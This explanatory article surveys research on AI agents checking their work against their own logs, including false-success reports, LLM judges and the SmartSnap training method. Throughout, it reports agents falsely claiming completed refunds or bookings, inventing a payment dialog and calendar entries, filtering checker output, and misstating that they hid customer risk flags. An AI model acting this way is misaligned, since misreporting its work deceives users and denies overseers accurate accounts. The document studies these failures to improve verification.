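# Can AI agents verify their own work by citing their own records?

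## What does it mean for an agent to check its work against its own record?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It sends commands to software tools, reads the results, and continues until it writes a closing message to the person who set the task. Agents fix bugs, book travel and handle customer complaints, often with nobody watching the individual steps, so the closing message may be most of what the person sees. That message can be wrong, but the software around the model usually keeps a record of every step. Checking the agent's work against this record means looking for an entry that establishes a claim in the message. An agent can do this before it replies, and it can cite the entry for each claim so that somebody else can repeat the check.

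### The loop and the record it leaves

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a software package for building agents. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, then responds with text, a request to run a tool, or both. The surrounding program, known as the scaffold or harness, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model responds again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request, and that response is the final message. In the documentation's example, someone asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes that the bug is fixed and all three tests pass.

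The stored sequence of these steps is the interaction record, which papers also call a trajectory, trace or transcript. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in this record. The guide distinguishes the record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

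*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the record as τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H), where a_t is the model's action at step t and s_t is the state from which it acts. For a language-model agent, s_t is the history of the interaction so far. The model therefore works only from text about the booking system.

An agent's record contains some text from the environment and some from the model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, separated the two in 5,851 recorded coding sessions. The model writes the plan and the closing report, while the scaffold logs the tool calls as they happen. In one session the model reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only file reads and text searches, with no test runs. Agreement between the plan and the report would not have verified that claim, because the model wrote both. The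 model does not write tool results, so they can contradict its account.

A logged tool call proves only that the model requested an action. *EvoIn* (2026), a paper on training agents, includes the instruction that a tool call "without a matching successful observation proves no fact". Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, likewise separates a proposed call from an executed one, because a safety gate may refuse the call before it runs.

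An agent's record can also contain model-written text where one would expect results. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, Anthropic's SDK replaces the older messages with a summary. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, it gets back only the second agent's final response. Even when the record contains genuine tool output, the model chooses which output to request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a real coding session in which an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only lines containing "Checked". It got back a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error.

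### A refund that failed

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and refund the $686 fare. The sum comes from an illustration in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), where an agent confirms a refund that the database does not contain. The rest of the case, including the agent's record of eight entries, is invented.

| Entry | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
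| 1 | customer | Instruction to cancel the flight and refund 686 dollars |
| 2 | model | Call to look up the booking |
| 3 | booking system | Booking active; refundable fare of 686 dollars, paid by card |
| 4 | model | Call to cancel the booking |
| 5 | booking system | Success; booking status now "cancelled" |
| 6 | model | Call to refund 686 dollars to the card |
| 7 | payment system | Error; request rejected, no refund created |
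| 8 | model | Final message reporting both the cancellation and the refund |

Half of the final message is true, but the other half makes the run a false success, Advani's term for a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, distinguishes two ways this can happen. In fourteen of the mismatches it describes, the agent made a claim with no tool evidence to support it. In four, as with the refund here, the claim contradicted a result that a tool had already returned.

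The agent could present its claim to the customer in several forms. It could simply assert, "Your flight is cancelled and I have refunded your 686 dollars," which the customer can believe or not. It could also give a rationale: "Your fare was refundable and you had paid by card, so after cancelling the booking I returned the full amount to that card." This sounds better informed, and entry 3 supports the part about the fare, but none of the reasons is evidence that the refund went through.

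A cited rationale ties each claim to an entry in the record: "The flight is cancelled (entry 5). Your fare was refundable (entry 3), and I returned 686 dollars to your card (entry 6)." But entry 6 is only the refund request, and the entry directly below it shows that the request was rejected. The claim about the refund is still false, but the citation makes that much easier to discover. Yang and colleagues hold that a claim of completion should also name the exact thing or version it concerns, the conditions of the check, and whatever remains unverified. An accurate message by that standard would report the cancellation, cite entry 7 for the rejected refund, and add that the airline still owes the money.

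### Existence, support, use and correctness

A citation raises four questions. The easiest is whether the cited entry exists, which a program can check by looking up the entry's number. If the agent had cited entry 12 for the refund, the check would have failed because the record stops at entry 8.

Entry 6 passes that check but fails on support, which requires that the cited entry, read on its own, establish the claim. Requesting a refund does not establish that one was made. Real failures of support can be harder to spot. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent off a fix for a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The record did contain a healthy result, but it showed an older version of the code, and the new build had not yet started.

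An entry can support a claim even if the model didn't use it, meaning that the model didn't rely on the entry when it produced the claim. Entry 5 exists and supports the statement that the flight is cancelled. But the model might have written that statement whatever entry 5 contained, because customer-service conversations tend to end that way, and then attached the citation. The same model confirmed a refund straight after an error. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization, and gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may take "Berlin" from a document it was given, or it may produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite the document because it agrees. The output is identical in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't show which one happened.

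An intervention can distinguish them. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing the evidence behind generated answers, removes a source from the model's input and checks whether the answer or the citations change. In the flight example, one could replace the success in entry 5 with an error and generate the final message again. If the message still reported a cancellation, that would be good evidence that the claim hadn't depended on entry 5.

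Finally, correctness is whether the flight is in fact cancelled, judged by something other than the agent's account. The claim can be false even if the model relied on entry 5 and would have reported a failure had it found one there. The booking system may have acknowledged the cancellation and then lost it, or a clerk may have reinstated the booking a minute later. For this reason, Huang's formal logic for agent records uses separate symbols for a returned record showing that a customer's contract has ended and for the contract having actually ended. The two coincide only under assumptions about how fresh and available the records are.

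Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets the first three conditions: the document was in the model's context, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which applies this definition to an agent for sustainable finance, calls the conditions existence, support and causality. Meeting them doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the source is mistaken. An agent can also make a true claim with a worthless citation, for example by citing a nonexistent entry 12 for the cancellation.

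### When a signal counts as evidence

Suppose a citation passes one of these checks. Whether that should raise anyone's confidence in the answer depends on how often wrong answers pass as well. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, for any verifier that accepts or rejects answers:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the signal appears when the answer is right divided by the rate when it is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 agent runs, 75 are right and 25 are wrong, so the odds start at 3.

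| Signal | Right runs with it (of 75) | Wrong runs with it (of 25) | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message reports success | 75 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Fluent rationale | 60 | 16 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 79% |
| Cited entries support every claim | 72 | 3 | 8 | 24 | 96% |

If an agent always reports success, its reports are not evidence of success, however confidently they are worded. In these invented figures, a fluent rationale is weak evidence that a run is right, and passing the support check is much stronger evidence. Failing the check is also informative, since 3 right runs and 22 wrong ones fail it, so the odds that a failing run is right are 3 to 22.

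The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. On harder tasks, where only one run in five is right, the odds of a correct answer start at 0.25. The same check, with its ratio of 8, raises them to 2, so a third of the answers that pass are still wrong.

The ratios of several checks multiply only if the checks' errors are independent, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Under that condition, a second check with a ratio of 8 would raise the odds from 24 to 192. If the second check repeats the first and passes the same three wrong runs, its additional ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 24.

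*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) turns the same idea into a stopping rule for a person questioning a model about a claim. Each passed check multiplies a running value by 1/q, where q is an upper bound on the chance that the check, as the person carries it out, passes a false claim. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim and stops. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ. If q is 0.2, two passed checks bring the value to 25, above the threshold of 20 for a 5 percent risk. The bound q has to account for the person's mistakes as well as the model's, such as an organizer misreading a correct time comparison.

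### Rereading, new tests and separate verifiers

The check that takes the least work is for the agent to reread its record before it answers. In the refund case that would be enough, because entry 7 already contains the failure. But rereading adds no information, so if the payment system had returned an unclear status instead of an error, the agent could not have told from the record whether the customer had been paid.

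In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on fifteen models with publicly available weights. In twelve tasks, they made the first call that should have changed something return an ambiguous status. The operation had taken effect in one version of each task but not in the other. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when it had taken effect, close to their 70 of 180 on the same tasks without the ambiguity, and 14 of 180 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither successfully queried the affected state nor successfully retried the call.

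Such a query is a new test, and it adds the environment's response to the record. To check the refund, the agent would query the payment system for refunds on the booking. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of its coding agent, includes a sample instruction that forbids the agent from reporting an interface change as complete just because the edit succeeded. The agent first has to open the page, click the new button and look for errors.

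Kwok and colleagues compare two runs of an agent that had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Both produced a faster query. One run waited the full five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other created a new database and never checked on the real one that the two queries gave the same results, and its answer was wrong. A test also covers only the conditions it runs under. Yang and colleagues describe a rebuilt plugin that passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real program. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

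The third option is to give the check to a separate verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model. *Loop engineering* recommends having a second agent with fresh context review code, because the first agent's reasoning has not influenced it. Much depends on what the verifier can inspect. If it receives only the record, it is just rereading that record for the agent. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that judge other agents, lets the judge act in the live environment after the run ends and tells it not to rely only on the text of the trajectory.

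*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks checks by what they compare an answer against. A model's own statement that it has checked something ranks lowest. Fixed rules derived from the task's text rank above that, and sources independent of whatever produced the answer, such as the result of running code, rank above those rules. Yin also gives a second language model's answer the lowest rank because, although it comes from outside the first model, the two may make the same mistakes. The more mistakes they share, the more often the second model will approve the first's wrong answers. Its approval is then weaker evidence that an answer is right, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. A payment system's list of refunds does not have that problem, though it can be out of date.

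## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Advani checked 9,876 recorded customer-service runs for false confirmations like the one in the refund case. The agents came from eight model families and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The runs come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records at an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. A program then compares the final database with the one the task calls for. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these, or 36 percent, the agent still claimed in its closing message that it had completed an action.

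False success made up 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telecom, where agents admitted most of their failures. Advani hypothesizes that this is because the simulated customer in telecom can also check the state and may immediately object to a false claim. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. The explanation remains a hypothesis because telecom is the only tau2-bench domain where the customer can check the state, and it had just 15 false successes.

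The share of failures reported as successes also varied widely by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani sorted the closing messages with two lists of text patterns, one for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and one for admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if its last message matches only the list of claims, and as an honest failure if it matches only the list of admissions. The 361 messages that matched both lists or neither count as ambiguous, so the true share of false successes could be higher than 36 percent. It could also be lower, because true statements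 can match the list of claims. For example, an agent that cancels the right flight but refunds the wrong amount has failed the task, but it can truthfully say "your flight has been cancelled", which matches that list.

A human reader classified 200 of the runs before seeing their labels and agreed with the patterns on 91.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. The sample left out the ambiguous messages, which are probably the hardest to classify.

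Advani also used a measure that doesn't depend on wording, taken from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and programs test the state of the apps. Advani excluded two agent designs that never wrote "fail", along with runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8 percent), the agent had written "success". The share was highest on the easiest tasks, where agents often claimed completion after very few calls. This confirms the pattern, but it is not a current rate, because the runs come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all several generations old.

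### False claims by newer models

Figures for newer models come from two robot benchmarks. In both, a language model controls a simulated robot through tools or code, decides when the task is done, and never sees the benchmark's verdict on whether it succeeded. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Astra did so in 70.9 percent of its own. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates on 25 other tasks. Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one harness and 11 of 41 with another.

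Part of this gap comes from attempts that hit a limit on tool calls or time before the agent could make any claim. Among failed attempts in which the agent stated a verdict, Opus 5 claimed success in 24 of 50 and Astra in 3 of 17. Astra's rate is still only a quarter of its rate in *RUIBench*. The closing command in *CodeActionBench* prompts the agent for an explicit true-or-false verdict on the task, which may make it more likely to admit failure. But the tasks in the two benchmarks also differ, and Astra's 17 verdicts are a small sample.

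The table converts these rates into likelihood ratios. The two ratios for Advani's data are upper limits because they assume that every successful run ended in a success claim.

| Runs | Failed runs ending in a success claim | Likelihood ratio of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail, eight model families | 47% | about 2 |
| Advani, telecom, eight model families | 3% | about 29 |
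| Bai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 1.2 |
| Bai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 1.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 27–34% | about 3 |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 6.5 |

In *RUIBench*, Opus 5.5 finished about 70 percent of its robot tasks overall and about 74 percent of those it reported as finished, so a person relying on its closing message would have learned almost nothing about whether a task was done.

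Bai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 made 70 percent of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Astra made 92 percent of its false claims that way. On a real robot arm, one program written by Opus 5.5 placed three dominoes without checking their spacing, and the agent then declared the task complete. The researchers also tried telling agents when an individual grasp or placement had failed, though a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still fail the task. This feedback lowered the share of failures in which the agent claimed completion from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, a difference of one episode in this small test.

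It is harder to say whether agents that make such claims have misjudged the state of the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, found that false reports of success were common when the agent had made no progress. Most of the other false reports came when the task was partly complete, and few or none came when it was nearly finished. An agent that reports success without any progress may have misjudged the situation, or it may be reporting success by default to end the run, and its behavior is the same in either case.

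Training may do little to discourage false reports if the reward depends only on the final state. *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on training environments, describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool rejected the attempt. In one run the agent apologized for the error. In the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later obtained permission, completed a delivery and received full reward.

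### Progress reports during a task

Software often acts on a model's claim of completion before any person reads it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 let a signal from the model decide whether work continues. In one tau2-bench run, an agent repairing a slow connection declared the task done and the program stopped, although the connection's measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200.

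Wang and colleagues then tested whether agents correctly report their progress during a task. In telecom tasks, the agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, changes made but work unfinished, or completed. To determine the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message and checked the state of the environment. They accepted either of the first two tags if the agent had not yet acted, because the environment looks the same in both cases.

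GPT-5.5 was right at 99 percent of checkpoints before it acted and at 87 percent once the task was complete, but at only 11.5 percent in between. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite trouble. It was right at every checkpoint in the middle of a task and at only 48 percent after completion. (Those figures for Astra ignore a formatting error. It wrapped its replies in a data format that hid the tags from the researchers' strict parser, under which it scored zero throughout.)

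Most of these mistakes understated progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the task as complete too early. All of Astra's wrong tags after completion were for an earlier stage. Excluding tasks that ended in a handover to a human, Astra had 42 opportunities to report completion before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved, and it never did. It may have treated "completed" as meaning that the customer was satisfied.

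Models that seldom make false claims of completion can also make them when another system has to finish the task. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models, although just as much work remained. Some of those reports may have referred only to the agent's own part. Even so, a program that shuts down the task when it reads "completed" would do so before the work was finished.

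### Actions that never took place

An agent can also claim an action that its record doesn't contain. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report such cases in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The researchers tested agents based on three unnamed large models on 12 office and customer-service tasks. Some agents claimed to have sent a message, uploaded a file or redacted information without making the necessary tool call. The researchers describe these as individual cases and give no rate.

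In the case they trace most closely, an agent had to book flights on a website and enter them in a calendar. It clicked the "Pay" button, and the tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a dialog confirming the payment. No tool output contained that dialog. The next snapshot still showed the payment form and its "Pay" button. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the page with the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google calendar, with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

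The calendar entries make this worse than a false sentence in a closing message, because the agent could truthfully cite them to show that the flights were in the calendar. Anyone who took them as evidence of a booking would be relying on information the agent had entered itself.

Another agent made a false claim about its own messages. While handling a refund, it noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on the account. It then sent the customer a message listing those flags. Afterwards it reported that it had handled the case "without revealing internal risk flags", although the message that disproved this was already in the record.

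### Why model judges missed false success

Many false claims contradict the record, so another model might catch them by reading it. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

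The best score from any judge was 0.640, which Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Even with the full task specification, which the agent never saw, Sonnet reached only 0.632. The judges gave too much weight to confident language. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure, whatever the outcome.

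The best judge score on AppWorld, where the judges were given only the sequence of calls to the apps, was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges mistook long sequences for successful ones, but the score is weak evidence that they were bad. They had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the test compares false successes with honest failures. The right answer is "no" for both groups, so a judge that answered every case correctly with equal confidence would score 0.5.

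Simple classifiers did much better. Advani trained them on counts of the words and word pairs in each run, or of the calls and call pairs for AppWorld. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached 0.83 in customer service and 0.95 on AppWorld. False successes on AppWorld tended to contain many calls that read data and few that changed anything.

The customer-service labels came from text patterns, so a classifier could have scored well just by relearning those patterns. Advani tested for this in two ways, on a random split of the runs. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases changed the AUROC by 0.001. A classifier given everything except the closing message reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one given only the closing message. The AppWorld result is further evidence on this question because its labels do not depend on the agents' wording.

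However, the classifiers learn the vocabulary of one kind of work. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they averaged below 0.70. Even in familiar domains, when they flagged a tenth of all runs, half of the flags were wrong. At that setting they caught 72 percent of false successes, while the best judge caught 13 percent. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes.

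All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may score differently. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the last camera images that the robot agent had already received. The judge recognized 70.2 percent of Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9 percent of Astra's. Astra's judge was the same model without the history of the run. How useful such a judge is also depends on how often it rejects true claims.

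The wording of the judge's question may matter too. Advani tried a checklist of five general questions, the same for every run, and Sonnet's score stayed at 0.576. Baek and colleagues instead wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task. In one run, an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but the judge found no attachment in the call that sent the email and marked the criterion as unmet. The judge also cited the agent's note, from two steps earlier, that it would not be able to attach the file.

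## How can an agent use its own history as proof?

The model judges in Advani's tests were given the whole run but still gave too much weight to a confident closing message. The agent could instead pick out the few entries in its record that show the task is done, and the verifier would judge only those. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this while operating Android phones. Their agent has to both complete the task and prove that it did. It can work on the proof while the phone is still in the state it left, whereas an outside verifier often starts after the test environment has shut down.

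### Citing entries by number

In SmartSnap, a piece of evidence is an action paired with its result, written (aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The action might be a tap on a switch, and the result is the description of the screen that the phone then returns. The software numbers these pairs as the agent works. When the agent finishes, it calls a tool named "submit" with a closing message and the numbers of one to three pairs. A program then copies the original pairs to the verifier, along with the task and the message.

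The agent therefore never writes out the evidence. If it had to describe a screen in its own words, it could leave out an error or invent the screen, as the flight-booking agent did when it reported a payment dialog that no tool had shown it. The agent can still cite the wrong pair's number, or a number that matches no pair, but this doesn't change what any pair contains. The closing message is still the agent's own text and may be false, but the verifier can compare it with the evidence.

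Pairing actions with results also stops the agent from misleading the reader in the way it did in the refund case, where it cited entry 6, its request to refund $686, and left out entry 7, the payment system's rejection. In SmartSnap's format the two entries are a single piece of evidence, so the agent could not submit the request without the error. The final screen alone, which Cai and colleagues also considered, can fail to show completed work, because an agent may fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page. For some tasks the verifier also has to compare the screen before and after an action.

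The copying guarantees only that this result followed this action. The program would copy the flight-booking agent's calendar entries for unbooked flights just as accurately. A genuine entry can also be about the wrong thing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, gives the example of an agent that looks up one charge on an account and refunds another. The lookup doesn't show that the refunded charge was a duplicate, even if the amounts match.

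### What the agent should submit

The agent's instructions contain three principles, which Cai and colleagues call completeness, conciseness and creativity. Completeness means including every interaction essential to the proof, so that the verifier doesn't fail a successful run for missing evidence. Conciseness means leaving out everything else, because irrelevant material costs money to read and may lead a model to approve a failed run.

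Most of a typical record is probably irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 1,177 steps from 96 runs of web agents and found that a person needed only 297, about a quarter, to check how the agent had reached its answer. They did not count failed attempts as evidence. That makes sense if a later attempt succeeded, but in the refund case the last attempt failed, and the customer needs to see that entry most.

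Creativity applies when the record doesn't contain the proof. The agent should then take further actions solely to produce it. Cai and colleagues give the example of installing a browser extension. The dialog box disappears after the agent clicks "Add extension", but this doesn't confirm that the browser has loaded the extension, so the agent should look for the new icon in the toolbar. This step doesn't advance the task, just as the query for refunds didn't advance the airline booking, so an agent has little reason to take it if its reward depends only on the final state. SmartSnap gives the agent a reason because the verifier receives only what the agent submits.

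### How the reward works

Cai and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on example runs that included the submission of evidence. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each task eight times and training favors the attempts that earned more than the group's average. The reward for an attempt is a sum of four terms:

R = R_format + R_validity + R_complete + R_concise

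| Term | When it applies | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output breaks the required format | −1.0 |
| Validity | The evidence is relevant to the task | +0.2 |
| Completion | The evidence also proves success | +0.8 |
| Conciseness | Grows with the amount of evidence | small penalty |

The verifier, DeepSeek-R1, judges the same evidence three times, and the agent gets the completion reward if at least two verdicts are favorable. Voting helps against random errors. If the model wrongly accepts the evidence with probability p each time, and the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least two wrong acceptances is 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.1, voting lowers the chance of a wrong acceptance to 0.028. But if the evidence is misleading enough that p is 0.9, voting raises it to 0.972.

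Relevant evidence earns a reward of 0.2 even when it proves failure, for example by showing that Wi-Fi is still on when the task was to turn it off. The agent thus has a reason to submit the right screen whatever it shows, but no similar reason to admit failure. Leaving aside the conciseness penalty, an agent that submits this screen gets 0.2 if it admits that it failed. If it claims success instead, it gets 0.2 when the verifier catches the mistake and 1.0 when the verifier misses it, so a false claim never lowers the reward and occasionally raises it. The agent's instructions also discourage admitting failure, since they forbid it to say that a task is impossible.

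### Results on AndroidLab

The researchers tested their agents on AndroidLab, a benchmark with 138 tasks in nine phone apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Prompting only | Ordinary fine-tuning | SmartSnap fine-tuning | SmartSnap with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 20.28 | 23.91 | 31.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.32 | 20.28 | 30.15 | 30.43 |
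| Qwen3-8B | 10.14 | 19.56 | 26.81 | 36.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.12 | 22.46 | 28.98 | 34.78 |

Qwen3-8B went from completing 14 tasks to 50, the same number as DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model, completed with prompting alone. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 726 training tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 27.

Cai and colleagues believe that preparing evidence teaches an agent to break a task into parts and check each one. That is plausible, but the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning cannot show it. The ordinary version learned from example runs in an existing dataset, while the SmartSnap version learned from new runs by DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Better examples could explain some or all of the rise from 27 tasks to 37. The SmartSnap version gained the other 13 tasks after reinforcement learning, which the ordinary version never received. Isolating the effect of citing evidence would require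 training another agent on the same new runs without the evidence steps, then giving it the same amount of reinforcement learning with a verifier that reads the whole run.

Another problem is that the researchers had a model, GLM4, read each full run and decide whether the task was complete, instead of using AndroidLab's own rules. SmartSnap's reinforcement learning rewards an agent for convincing a model judge, but the prompted models and the ordinary fine-tuned ones had no such training. Some of the gain may therefore come from runs that look more convincing to GLM4.

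The paper also doesn't measure how well submitted evidence predicts true success. That would require the likelihood ratio, which compares how often evidence is accepted from successful runs with how often it is accepted from failed ones, and something other than a model's reading would have to determine which runs succeeded. The rise in task success doesn't show whether this ratio improved, because an agent can get better at its tasks while its evidence from failed runs stays just as persuasive. By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average, but they may have learned either to find the decisive screen or just to submit what DeepSeek-R1 would accept.

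### Genuine entries can hide a later failure

In the refund case, the agent has three pairs to choose from: the lookup (entries 2 and 3), the cancellation (4 and 5) and the rejected refund (6 and 7). Suppose it claims to have refunded the money but submits only the lookup and the cancellation. SmartSnap's verifier follows this rule: "What is not shown in the evidence is assumed not to have happened." No refund appears in the evidence, so the verifier rejects the claim.

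In a different case, the payment system accepts the refund in entry 7, but a later entry shows that the bank sent the money back because the customer's card account was closed. The agent submits only entries 6 and 7, which are genuine and unaltered and show a refund of $686. Because the bank's return of the money isn't in the evidence, the verifier assumes it didn't happen, and the rule that protected the customer earlier now works against them. The instruction to prefer the later of two conflicting screens doesn't help, because the verifier can compare only the screens it has received.

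The agent is instructed to submit only what proves success, and it gets a higher reward when the verifier accepts, so it can mislead the verifier even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The missing claim here is that nothing undid the refund afterwards. Selected entries cannot prove that something is absent from the record, so somebody has to search the rest of it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses a separate verifier to check an agent's run claim by claim. The verifier treats a statement that something is absent as a guide to what to look for, not as evidence.

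Access to the whole record would solve the changed refund case if the verifier noticed the later entry. To measure how much hidden entries matter, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, concealed steps in runs that model verifiers had judged correctly. Folding several steps into one or hiding a second agent's work made about 31 percent of the correct verdicts wrong or unusable. Removing earlier history did the same to 20 percent. Restoring the missing steps repaired 85.5 percent of these failures. Verifiers that had to identify their evidence before deciding were more likely to give no verdict, which is safer than giving a wrong one. The study used fixed rules to select what to hide, so it doesn't show how far an agent could mislead a verifier by choosing which steps to hide.

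Models can make mistakes when they check long records. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested model judges on recordings of people using computers, with a median length of 121 steps. Each recording was paired with either an instruction it satisfied or a similar one it did not. On the 528 hardest cases, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 71.8 percent of the recordings that satisfied the instruction and rejected 90 percent of those that did not, for a balanced accuracy of 80.9 percent. When GPT-5.5 received the recording all at once, its balanced accuracy was 68.6 percent, though some other models did better that way. In one 195-step recording, Claude Opus 4.7 missed that the user had published a changelog nobody had asked for, which is the kind of entry an agent would leave out when choosing which of its own records to cite.

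So it seems best to treat the agent's list as a place for the verifier to start, and to let it search everything else.

Another reply is to stop the agent from deciding what needs proof. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026), an agent can declare a task complete only if it cites valid entries for every item on a list of requirements that it did not write. A program checks this, and in tests on synthetic tasks it accepted none of 288 faulty completions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that read the full record, accepted 56 of them and rejected 18 of 36 sound ones. When Liu switched off the check for missing items, the program accepted all 36 incomplete answers in the test. However, Liu had designed the program to catch these faults, and the list itself can be incomplete. If it requires only that the payment system created a refund, the changed refund case still passes.

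A requirement can also rule out outdated evidence. *Loop Engineering: Version-Bound, Evidence-Gated Coordination* (2026), a paper on coding agents that shares its main title with Anthropic's guide, accepts a test result only if it comes from the current version of the code. Any edit after the test invalidates the result. For a refund, the equivalent would be checking its status just before the agent replies.

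Even the full record can't show whether a task succeeded if the agent never looked at the relevant evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to inspect a computer after an agent had stopped work on it. The verifier's verdicts matched the true outcome in 74.1 percent of cases when it saw only the recorded actions and the last screenshots, and in 82 percent when it could also inspect the computer for up to two rounds. In one task, every slide in a presentation needed notes. The verifier looked for a slide without notes and found one, which proved that the task had failed. SmartSnap's agent also takes extra actions to gather evidence, but it does so to show that it succeeded, so it has little reason to look for a slide without notes.

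### Replaying the entire record

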